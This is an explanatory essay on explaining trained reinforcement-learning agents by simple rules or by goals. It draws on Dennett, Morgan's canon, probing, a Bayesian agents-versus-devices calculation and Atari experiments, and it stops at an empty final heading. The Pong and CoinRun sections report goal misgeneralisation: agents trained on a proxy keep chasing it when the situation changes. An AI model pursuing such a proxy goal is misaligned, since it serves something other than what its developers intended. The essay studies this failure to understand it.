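# Explaining learned AI agents by simple behavioural rules rather than internal goals

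## Rules and goals as rival explanations of behaviour

Researchers train many artificial agents, such as programs that play games or steer simulated robots, by letting them act and reinforcing whatever works. The resulting agents often behave as if they wanted something, and people tend to explain this behaviour by naming a goal, such as winning the game or reaching a door. Another kind of explanation gives only a rule, a short statement of what the agent does in which circumstances, without mentioning wants. Both explanations can fit all the behaviour observed so far, but they make different predictions about untried situations. If something blocks the usual way of acting, an agent with a goal should look for another, while an agent that follows a rule should carry on as before.

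### How reward shapes a policy

Many of these agents come out of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and a scoring function that the developers chose assigns a number, the reward, to what has happened. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. In modern agents a neural network computes the policy, and the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, fix which action gets which probability. Training runs in a loop: the current policy acts for a while, the training algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action, and it then nudges the weights so that actions with better results become more probable. Later rewards usually count for less. In the definition that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use, the value of a policy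 comes to

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E stands for the expected value, each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the value at the start.

A robot in a simulated corridor might earn a reward whenever it reaches a charging point, which always stands at the east end during training. A policy of "go east" would earn full reward, and so would a policy of heading for the charger wherever it is, so the reward gives no reason to expect one over the other. Training uses the reward to adjust the policy's weights, but the robot does not need to observe the reward, and the policy runs without it once training stops. Knowing that the developers rewarded the robot for reaching the charger is therefore not enough to tell whether anything inside the robot represents the charger, let alone reward.

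*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The obvious candidate for a language model's goal is reducing the training loss, the error score that training pushes down. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that models have this goal in mind, just as they doubt that animals think about their genetic fitness, although evolution selected for it. The philosopher Dennett (1981) addressed an older form of the problem in *True Believers*. A behaviourist might hold that "she wants ice cream" is shorthand for a history in which eating ice cream had rewarding results. Even if that were true, Dennett replied, it would reveal very little about how the machinery inside her regulates what she does.

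### Two senses of having a goal

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A behavioural rule is an observer's short description of what an agent does in particular circumstances. It does not mention what the agent is trying to achieve, and it may capture the agent's dispositions only roughly. A heuristic is a shortcut that usually gives a good action without working out the consequences, such as taking any chess piece that the opponent has left undefended. Look-ahead takes more work than a heuristic, because the agent computes the consequences of future moves before choosing the present one. A goal is an outcome that an agent adjusts its actions to reach when circumstances change. A goal attribution is a claim that a system has a particular goal, made to explain or predict what the system does.

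That definition of a goal concerns conduct alone. Many people mean something more by the word, namely that the agent contains a representation of the outcome, some internal state that stands for it and guides the choice of action. The behavioural sense and the representational sense can come apart. Smith and colleagues draw the same line for beliefs. On the view they prefer, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does; an explicit internal representation would perhaps be enough for belief, but it is not necessary. Their opponents require one. (Philosophers also dispute whether such attributions can be literally true of a system or are merely useful.)

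Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to illustrate the difference. It contains a policy network that can play at a high level by reacting to the position, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of that network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is only four words long and predicts a good deal. We can therefore say that the network has a goal in the behavioural sense without first finding a representation of winning inside it.

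Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a standard for how much adjusting the behavioural sense requires, which he called the unity condition. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of some chemical in the water, one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes share no single stimulus or pattern of movement, only the fact that each time the animal could do something to get food, and did it. Mentioning the goal is useful here because it supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

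Bennett also allowed for mistakes. An animal that snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark is still seeking food, because the situation resembles, to its senses, one in which it could catch a fly. Trained agents need the same allowance, because an agent can have a goal and fail to achieve it. But someone willing to excuse every failure as a mistake could defend any goal attribution.

### The three stances, and the thermostat

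Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the system will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This fails when the clock can't work as designed, such as when it is full of liquid helium, and then only physics helps. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when reasoning that the computer won't capture a knight because doing so would lose a rook later. Explaining an agent by a behavioural rule is closest to taking the design stance,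 although nobody designed a trained network's policy.

Dennett held that anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but that how well it then predicts is an objective matter. In his own example, a lectern could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there, which would explain why it doesn't move. He ruled the lectern out because this description yields no prediction that we did not already have. He also thought it beyond doubt that descriptions in terms of belief and desire pick out a real pattern in what people do. That a matching pattern inside the brain produces it was a separate claim, which he thought likely in some form but far from assured. Similarly, a researcher who shows that a goal predicts a network's behaviour has found a pattern in the behaviour but has not yet discovered what produces it.

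The thermostat is the standard borderline case. It can be described as following the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" or as having the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Orseau and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are about equally simple, and their paper goes on to calculate such comparisons with Bayes' rule. The descriptions also predict nearly the same behaviour. If someone holds a candle under the sensor in a freezing room, the rule predicts that the heating will stop, and so does the goal if we add that the thermostat now "believes" the room is warm.

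Dennett was willing to attribute minimal beliefs and desires to a thermostat. He noted that the same mechanism could regulate the level of a water tank or the speed of a train, so hardly anything about it concerns heat in particular. It becomes less suited to other jobs as it gains abilities such as seeing that occupants are shivering, working out from geography that Winnipeg is cold in December, and shopping around for boiler fuel. Dennett saw no precise point in this progression at which real representation begins. Bennett thought this too lenient, because thermostats don't meet the unity condition and so don't qualify for even minimal beliefs and desires. His stricter standard is more useful for trained agents, since it directs attention to what an agent does when its ordinary means fail.

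### Morgan's canon

When a rule and a goal fit the observations equally well, it is tempting to prefer the rule on principle. Researchers who study animal minds have argued about such a principle since 1894, when the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one suffices. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that Morgan's dog learned to open a gate after escaping by accidentally lifting the latch with its head. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog understood latches.

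Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* rejects both a cautious and a bold reading of the canon. On the cautious reading, researchers should withhold the higher explanation until they have eliminated the lower ones, while on the bold reading they should accept the lower explanation by default. Fitzpatrick's main objection to the bold reading is that researchers would accept an explanation precisely when the data fail to support it over its rival. Crediting an animal with too little is an error, as is crediting it with too much, and a researcher without decisive evidence can stay neutral.

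Simplicity does not justify the default, because different ways of measuring it conflict. Suppose chimpanzees and humans behave alike in some task. Attributing the behaviour to one sophisticated capacity inherited from a common ancestor requires fewer evolutionary changes than positing two separate mechanisms, but it credits the chimpanzee with a richer psychology. Explaining the behaviour by conditioning may also require more assumptions about the animal's past experience. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

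A narrower use of the canon survives these objections. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it can still guide research when investigators have independent reason to think that the animal has the simple capacity in question. For a trained network, the closest equivalent is the training record. If "go east" would have earned the robot full reward in every corridor it met, the rule is a serious candidate, though the record alone is no reason to believe it, and researchers should test it before concluding that the robot seeks chargers.

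### Discriminating tests, probes and interventions

A discriminating test is a situation in which the rule and the goal predict different actions. For the robot, moving the charger to the west end creates such a situation. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once outside. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting on a conditioned habit, since a dog that kept track of its owner's beliefs would have reason to stop.

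Such a test can only decide between the specific rule and the specific goal that the experimenter thought of. A robot that turns west is not following the rule "go east", but it may still be following "head for the brightest object". Smith and colleagues stress a further difficulty with language models. Changing the scenario may also change what the model takes to be true, or lead it to play a role, in which case the experimenter has altered more than one thing at once.

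To learn what produces the behaviour, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read specific information from them. The experimenter runs the network on many inputs, records the activations, labels each record with the property of interest (say, whether the charger is to the east or west) and trains the probe on some of the records. If the probe then labels the remaining records correctly, the activations contain the information.

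A network's internal states may encode a property that the network does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that because a probe is separate from the network, its success does not show whether the property plays any part in the network's own predictions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a toy network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and a third holds k. The output takes the unit with the full sum and multiplies the other two by zero. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the i + j unit recovers the partial sum perfectly, but setting that unit to any other value would still give an output of 9.

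The same thing happens in networks that were not built to demonstrate it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe of one such network still distinguished past from present with 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was practically the same for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary mixed text. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations that the networks started with. In a further comparison, starting with random ones instead cut accuracy from about 82 to 61 per cent.

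A powerful probe may compute the property itself. The robot's raw camera image already contains enough information to locate the charger, so a powerful enough classifier could extract the position from it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes fitted to random representations.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. One kind removes information. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction along which a probe found the property, the experimenter replaces h with

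h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w. If performance then drops sharply, the deleted information probably contributed to it. If nothing changes, the network may still use the information, Barez and colleagues caution, because it may hold a second copy or have another route to the same result. Removal can also damage neighbouring information, which muddies a positive finding.

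In activation patching, another kind of intervention, researchers copy the relevant part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output shifts to match the first input. They can also edit the activations directly and check the output in the same way. In a well-known success, probes recovered the state of the board from the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. When experimenters edited that representation, the network's output changed to match the altered board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes this as evidence that the network itself uses the representation.

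A network's representation of a board is not a goal, even if the network uses it. Suppose an experimenter overwrites "charger east" with "charger west" inside the robot, and the robot turns round. The charger's represented position evidently guides the robot's movements, but a robot following the simple rule "move towards the charger" would also turn round. To get evidence of a goal in the representational sense, the experimenter would have to make the same edit in changed circumstances and find that it sends the robot west by whatever route is open, including one that first leads away from the charger.

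## Choosing between a rule and a goal with Bayes' rule: a triangle in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues replaced informal judgements, like those about the thermostat, with a calculation. They treat a system as a black box that receives an observation and returns an action at every step, and compare two kinds of description. A device description maps past observations and actions directly to the probabilities of the next action. An agent description specifies a function that the system optimises, so predicting the next action requires working out which actions serve that function best. The calculation uses behaviour alone to give the probability that the system is an agent in this narrow sense.

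The test system is a yellow triangle in a small maze with red, green, blue and magenta balloons in fixed positions. The triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. Nobody trained it, and the experimenter chooses its moves, so it has no internal mechanism to discover. The only question is which description fits its path.

A device responds only to its last action and the contents of the cell it faces in that direction. The cell can be empty, a wall, or one of the four balloons, so with four possible last actions there are 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four actions to each context, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, or about 280 trillion. One of them goes straight until it faces a wall and then turns. There are only four possible goals, one for each balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 everywhere else. But an agent description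 also includes the map and the triangle's position, which a program uses to compute the best moves.

### The two mixtures

Orseau and colleagues do not pick out the best device and the best goal. They take a weighted average, called a mixture, over all the candidates of each kind. If x stands for the observations and y for the actions, the two mixtures are

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d · d(y|x)

M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y|x)

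Here d(y|x) is the probability that device d would have produced the observed actions, and π_u(y|x) is the same probability for an agent with goal u. The weights in each sum add up to 1. Both mixtures start with a prior probability of one half, and the halves cancel when we apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x))

Averaging penalises flexible sets of rules. A set that could fit any path has to spread its probability over all paths, which leaves little for the one the triangle actually took.

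The grid-world devices can be unreliable, taking different actions in the same context on different occasions. If the triangle has visited a context n times and taken the four actions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, that context contributes the factor

3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (n + 3)!

and M_d is the product of these factors. The formula comes from treating every possible set of four action probabilities as equally likely beforehand. We can also get it step by step, by giving each action a probability of (times already taken in this context + 1) / (visits so far + 4). The first action in a new context gets 1/4. If the triangle keeps repeating that action, its probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

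Agents can make mistakes too. An agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε, and every error rate ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. If k of the T actions were optimal for goal u, then

π_u(y|x) = A · B · 1/(T + 1) · 1/C(T, k)

For each optimal step, the factor A divides by the number of equally good actions. For each mistake, B divides by the number of actions that would have been mistakes. The fraction 1/(T + 1) is the probability of exactly k optimal steps when we know nothing about the error rate. C(T, k) is the number of orders in which k optimal steps can fall among T steps, so dividing 1/(T + 1) by it gives the probability of the order that occurred.

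### Two paths worked through

Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along an open corridor. The context is the same each time (empty cell ahead, last action "right"), and each move is the only optimal one for reaching the magenta balloon. The device mixture gives this path a probability of

6 / (11 · 12 · 13) ≈ 0.0035

which is the formula above with n = n₁ = 10. For the magenta goal, A and B are both 1, because there were no ties and no mistakes. C(10, 10) is also 1, since ten optimal steps out of ten can come in only one order. What remains is 1/11, for the unknown error rate, and the goal's weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture gives the path about 0.023. If the other three goals add practically nothing, the probability of "agent" is 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

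An eleventh step can help distinguish the two hypotheses if the balloon lies up a side passage while the corridor continues to the right. The device mixture gives "up" a probability of 1/14 and "right" 11/14. An agent seeking the magenta balloon goes up with probability 11/12 and right with probability 1/36. If the triangle goes up, the probability of "agent" rises to about 0.99. If it continues right, the probability falls to about 0.19, which reverses the conclusion from the first ten steps.

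Now suppose the triangle paces back and forth between two cells in the middle of a corridor for twelve steps. It is in one context after each move right and in another after each move left, and it always takes the same action in each. The device mixture multiplies two equal factors:

(6 / (7 · 8 · 9))² = (1/84)² ≈ 1.4 in 10,000

If every balloon lies beyond one end of the corridor or the other, six steps are the only optimal move for any given goal and the other six are mistakes. Each mistake could have been any of three actions, so B is (1/3)⁶. The unknown error rate contributes 1/13, and there are 924 orders in which six of twelve steps can be optimal. Multiplying gives

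(1/3)⁶ · 1/13 · 1/924 ≈ 1.1 in 10 million

for each goal, and the average over the four goals is the same. "Device" wins by about 1,240 to 1.

### The experiments

Orseau and colleagues reported each likelihood as a negative natural logarithm, so a smaller score means a better fit. A gap of about 7 between two scores means one description made the path roughly a thousand times more probable than the other.

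| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Changing balloons midway, one goal throughout | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
| The same path, goal changes allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
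| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

(The paper's posterior for the wall-following path implies a smaller gap than its likelihoods do, but the device wins overwhelmingly on either figure.)

The detour shows that the method can favour "agent" even when the triangle moves quite inefficiently. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but "agent" still won easily because the balloon is hard to reach and a short-sighted device is a poor explanation of how the triangle got there at all.

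On the random path the posterior for "device" is 0.92, but both mixtures fit the path worse than a model that gives every action a probability of 1/4, which scores 100 × ln 4, or 138.6. The posterior only compares the two descriptions with each other, so we also need to look at the likelihoods to see whether either fits well.

In the most instructive path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before reaching it. If an agent can have only one goal, much of this path must count as mistakes, so the calculation favours the device by a factor of about a trillion. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change. Their switching prior gives a change of goal at step t a probability of 1/(t + 1), so each switch carries only a small penalty. This prior did not combine well with averaging over every error rate, so they used 50 fixed values of ε instead. With switching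 allowed, the calculation favours the agent by a factor of about 700 trillion. It also tracks which goal is currently likely, and gives the green balloon a probability near 1 only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor. People do change their minds, so allowing for it seems reasonable. But the path was the same in both calculations, and the result reversed because the experimenters had allowed another kind of agent.

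### Which rules and which goals

The result depends just as much on the list of rules. In the first worked example, a triangle that only repeated one move had a 0.87 posterior probability of being an agent. The device mixture fit the path poorly because its prior did not favour consistent movement. Suppose we replace the mixture with four rules, "always go right" and its counterparts for the other directions, each with a weight of 1/4 and an unknown error rate. The devices now also give the path a probability of (1/4)(1/11), and the posterior falls to exactly one half.

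The calculation also included only four goals. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say of the wall-following triangle that "it wants to avoid walls", but that goal was not among the four. The calculation therefore showed only that the rule explains this path better than balloon-seeking does.

If we add more goals, we may include one that values every outcome equally. Every action is optimal for such a goal, so it is consistent with anything a system does, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) notes. The Bayesian method can handle this case because the factor A splits the probability among tied actions. An indifferent goal therefore gives each action a probability of 1/4 and predicts no better than guessing.

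Goals tailored to fit the behaviour are harder to handle. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment. They imagine an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently rules out success. Optimal behaviour therefore has no special feature by which an observer could recognise an agent. They say that the approach in *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor co-wrote, would need to overcome this difficulty.

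The theorem doesn't defeat the approach, though. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent by such a belief is rarely if ever fruitful, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. A Bayesian prior can rank them by giving contrived goals very little weight. The ranking then depends mostly on the weights, and someone has to justify them.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, draw a more sweeping conclusion from related problems with other measures, including the maximum-entropy measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They argue that a goal-directedness score is never objective and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept part of this, since they call their own probability subjective. But a comparison that depends on its hypotheses can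 still be informative. Anyone can check that, given the stated rules and goals, the pacing triangle fits "device" 1,240 times better.

### Weighting by simplicity

We could avoid choosing candidates by hand by including every computable device and goal, weighted by simplicity. Solomonoff's prior gives a device whose shortest program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A device that predicts the behaviour well will dominate the device mixture after enough observations, however small its initial weight.

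This blurs the distinction between rules and goals. The set of all computable devices includes programs that take a description of a goal, calculate which actions would achieve it and output those actions. Orseau and colleagues call such a program an interpreter. If the interpreter is c bits long, any agent can be rewritten as a device whose description is about c bits longer. The odds in favour of "agent" can therefore never exceed roughly 2^c to 1, no matter how long we watch. Since c may be large, this bound may not matter much in practice. The bigger problem is that the most probable device could be a planner with a goal written into it, in which case the verdict "device" would no longer mean that a simple rule explains the behaviour.

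Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalizes programs for computing time. Planning takes time, so this prior gives less weight to devices that plan. But the agent mixture isn't penalized for planning time, so if every device can also be written as an agent, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a harsher penalty on goals, for example weighting an ℓ-bit goal by 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). For a 20-bit goal, this changes the weight from about one in a million to one in a trillion, which is enough to reverse a close verdict. They don't derive the factor of two, and the experiments didn't test it because the four goals had equal weights.

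### Goals as short descriptions

A related proposal uses description length itself to judge whether a policy is goal-directed. A policy for a maze could be a table listing an action for every position. If the actions are arbitrary, the table has no shorter description, and it needs new entries whenever the maze grows. But "go to the exit by the shortest route" stays the same length in a maze of any size, and together with the map it determines the whole policy.

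A short description is not enough, however. A policy of always taking action A has about the shortest description possible, yet it does nothing to ensure that it can keep taking A if something interferes. We could say that its goal is to take A and that it pursues this goal badly, but as with Dennett's lectern, that adds no new predictions. Abel and colleagues give the similar example of a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°, whatever the room is like. We could equally well say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20°.

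Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, avoids this by measuring how much shorter the goal is than the policy. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that produces something, and let M fix the system's prior beliefs. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over u and M of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ]

For each candidate goal u and set of beliefs, we take the length of the shortest policy π′ that serves u at least as well as π does, and subtract the length of the goal and beliefs. The score of π is the highest result over all goals and beliefs. It cannot exceed the length of π, because π itself is one of the policies that do at least as well. "Always take A" is only a few bits long, so it scores close to zero. A complicated policy also scores close to zero if the only goal that fits it is "do exactly what this policy does", because that goal is about as long as the policy.

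This solves the counterexample, but K ignores running time, which matters a great deal for trained networks. A 50,000-byte program could train a chess network with a billion bytes of weights by having it play against itself. Running the program reproduces the network, so K is at most about 50,000 bytes, whatever the network has learned. Exhaustive search through every possible game would need even less code and would play perfectly, but it would take far too long to run. An excellent chess player might therefore get a low score. Kosoy expects to have to replace K with a measure that accounts for limited computing power.

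Nobody can compute the maximum over all goals either. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a measure of simplicity that is easier to compute, in which a goal is simple if it assigns rewards to only a few states or transitions. They generated some policies at random and others by optimising such sparse rewards, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A policy's score is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the policy belongs to the optimised group. In artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state.

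Results in a larger taxi-driving game were less encouraging. Xu and Rivera took trained policies covering 500 states and changed 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The problem may be the classifiers or the training examples rather than sparsity as a measure, but a usable test would have to detect that the taxi can no longer deliver its passengers.

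## A Pong player that follows its opponent's paddle

Agents that play the video game Pong are trained networks, unlike the triangle in the grid world, but their behaviour can also be explained by either a rule or an obvious goal. Each Pong player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. A player wins a point when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins the game. Researchers report the final difference in points, so scores run from −21 to 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents with scores such as 16 were largely following a rule of staying level with the opponent's paddle, even though they appeared to be trying to hit the ball past the opponent.

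The rule works because the computer opponent in the Atari version moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. The game's graphics make the ball flicker, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable sign of the ball's position than the image of the ball.

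### How the rule came to light

Delfosse and colleagues built agents whose decisions people can read. One program lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and fixed formulas compute relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these numbers. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers that ends in an action. In the Pong position they examined, the tree's action depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball.

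Standard Atari agents have no such list of objects. Their networks receive the last four frames as raw images. Researchers often inspect these networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, as we would expect if the agent were trying to send the ball past its opponent. But a map doesn't show how the network uses the highlighted parts. An agent that positions its paddle mainly by the ball could produce the same map as one that positions it mainly by the opponent's paddle.

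Two altered versions of Pong tested whether the agents relied on the opponent's paddle. In one, the opponent plays as usual but its paddle is invisible. In the other, the "lazy" opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. In ordinary Pong, the standard agents, trained with the common algorithm PPO, averaged 16.4, and the readable agents averaged 17.2. With the opponent hidden, both kinds played about as badly as a player choosing random moves, who scores −20.7.

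Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) reported in *HackAtari* that PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start scored 18.1, so the altered game was learnable. The agents that scored −12.6 still won about eight points a game, while an agent playing at random won about one. They may have made some use of the ball. The stationary paddle may also have helped them, since it marks the height from which the ball set out.

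The readable agents were easy to correct. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from the list of objects and trained new agents. These played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the ball alone evidently provides enough information.

### Why a matching decision tree is not enough

Researchers can also fit a decision tree to an agent that was not designed to be readable. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, did this for 13 games. They recorded a trained network playing, grouped adjacent pixels of the same colour into objects, and listed each object's position and velocity. They then fitted a tree to predict the network's action from that list. The Pong tree predicted 90 per cent of the actions, even in Pong games that they had not used to fit it. It predicted about 82 per cent when the game sometimes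 repeated the previous action at random.

A close match like this doesn't show that the network uses the tree's rule. The ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, so a tree that uses the ball's position and a tree that uses the paddle's could both predict ordinary play well. The errors may also occur at the moments that matter most, such as just before the ball arrives. The readable agents' trees played the game themselves, so each tree was the policy, but a tree that predicts the moves of a separate network that reads pixels gives us only a hypothesis about that network.

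Sieusahai and Guzdial recognised that their tree might be "getting the right answer for the wrong reason", so they altered the objects that mattered most to its predictions and showed the network the altered positions. In Pong, the network changed its action in 92.8 per cent of them. The network is therefore sensitive to those objects, but this measure counts any change of action, even one the tree did not predict. A stricter test would move only the ball or only the opponent's paddle, then check whether the network responds in the direction the tree predicts.

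### Simpler games, worse scores

An agent that does badly in a harder version of its game may have learned the right approach but lack the skill. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this ambiguity by using simplifications, which are changes that should not lower people's scores. Their expanded version of the HackAtari tool alters the game's memory while the game runs. To make the Pong opponent lazy, for instance, it resets the opponent's paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is heading for the agent.

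The study tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents came from six algorithms that learn from pixels and several object-centric methods, which receive either a list of objects or an image that isolates them. All had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames. Every kind of agent did markedly worse on the variations overall. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, stopping all the cars makes the crossing trivial, yet the scores of agents trained with the DQN algorithm fell from 27 points to 0, and those of PPO agents fell from 31 to about 8.

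For comparison, 160 people completed an online experiment, and Blüml and colleagues kept the data from 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, including Freeway, where their average rose from 18 to 36. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, whose maze had a new layout.

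To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues measured how far a player's advantage over random play changed:

change = [(A′ − R′) − (A − R)] / |A − R|

A is the player's score in the original game and R is the score of random play. A′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. A change of −100 per cent means that the player has become no better than random. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions, which gives these results:

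| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| Human volunteers | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The human comparison is weaker evidence for Pong than for most of the other games. The volunteers lost heavily in both versions, so their scores had little room to fall, and against the lazy opponent they did only slightly better than the PPO agents. Agents that trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 points, which is better evidence that the change doesn't make Pong harder.

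IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, was the main exception among the pixel-based agents. Its average across the variations stayed above that of expert human players. Blüml and colleagues suggest that how it collects data and updates its policy may help, but they did not test this. Despite this average, IMPALA lost more than half its advantage over random play on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison.

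The readable decision-tree agents had the smallest overall drop, at 20 per cent. Object-centric agents handled colour changes well, but most gameplay changes still badly hurt their performance.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results show that the agents are brittle, but we can't infer from a drop in score how an agent was playing before the game was changed. In Breakout, another game with a ball and paddle, colouring both red cut PPO's score from 391 to 4. The network may have failed to recognise them.

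In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, and the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the experimenters removed the monkeys and falling coconuts. But punching monkeys earns more points in the original game than rescuing the joey, so even an agent that had learned exactly what it was rewarded for would have lost its main source of points. We have better reason to believe in a particular rule for Pong, because the readable tree suggested it and the experiment with the lazy opponent then tested it without changing how anything looked.

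*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games as programs that run on graphics processors, so researchers can edit the rules directly instead of overwriting the game's memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again tended to do worse when the games changed. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, agents learned the same shortcuts as in the originals. Training an agent from pixels for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so a researcher who suspects a shortcut can test for it and train a corrected agent on the same day.

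### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The levels differ in layout and appearance, but during training the coin is always at the end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earn the same reward. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, the trained agents missed it and went to the end of the level.

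The CoinRun result is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, which means competent behaviour in new situations that serves something other than what training was meant to teach. Delfosse and colleagues also apply the term to Pong, but it fits less well there because the Pong agents lost most of their points, whereas the CoinRun agents still got through the levels. The Pong agents may have been successfully staying level with a stationary paddle. We could find out by recording where their paddles went, but not from their scores alone.

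Moving the coin counts against the goal of getting the coin, but it doesn't establish that the agents were following a mere rule. They may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level. Different layouts require different runs and jumps, which is the kind of flexibility that Bennett's unity condition asks for. To distinguish this goal from a rule such as "keep going right, and jump over whatever is in the way", an experimenter could build a level whose end lies to the left. (A similar question arises for a maze-solving network that heads both for cheese and for a corner.)

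### No goal, or a bad sensor?

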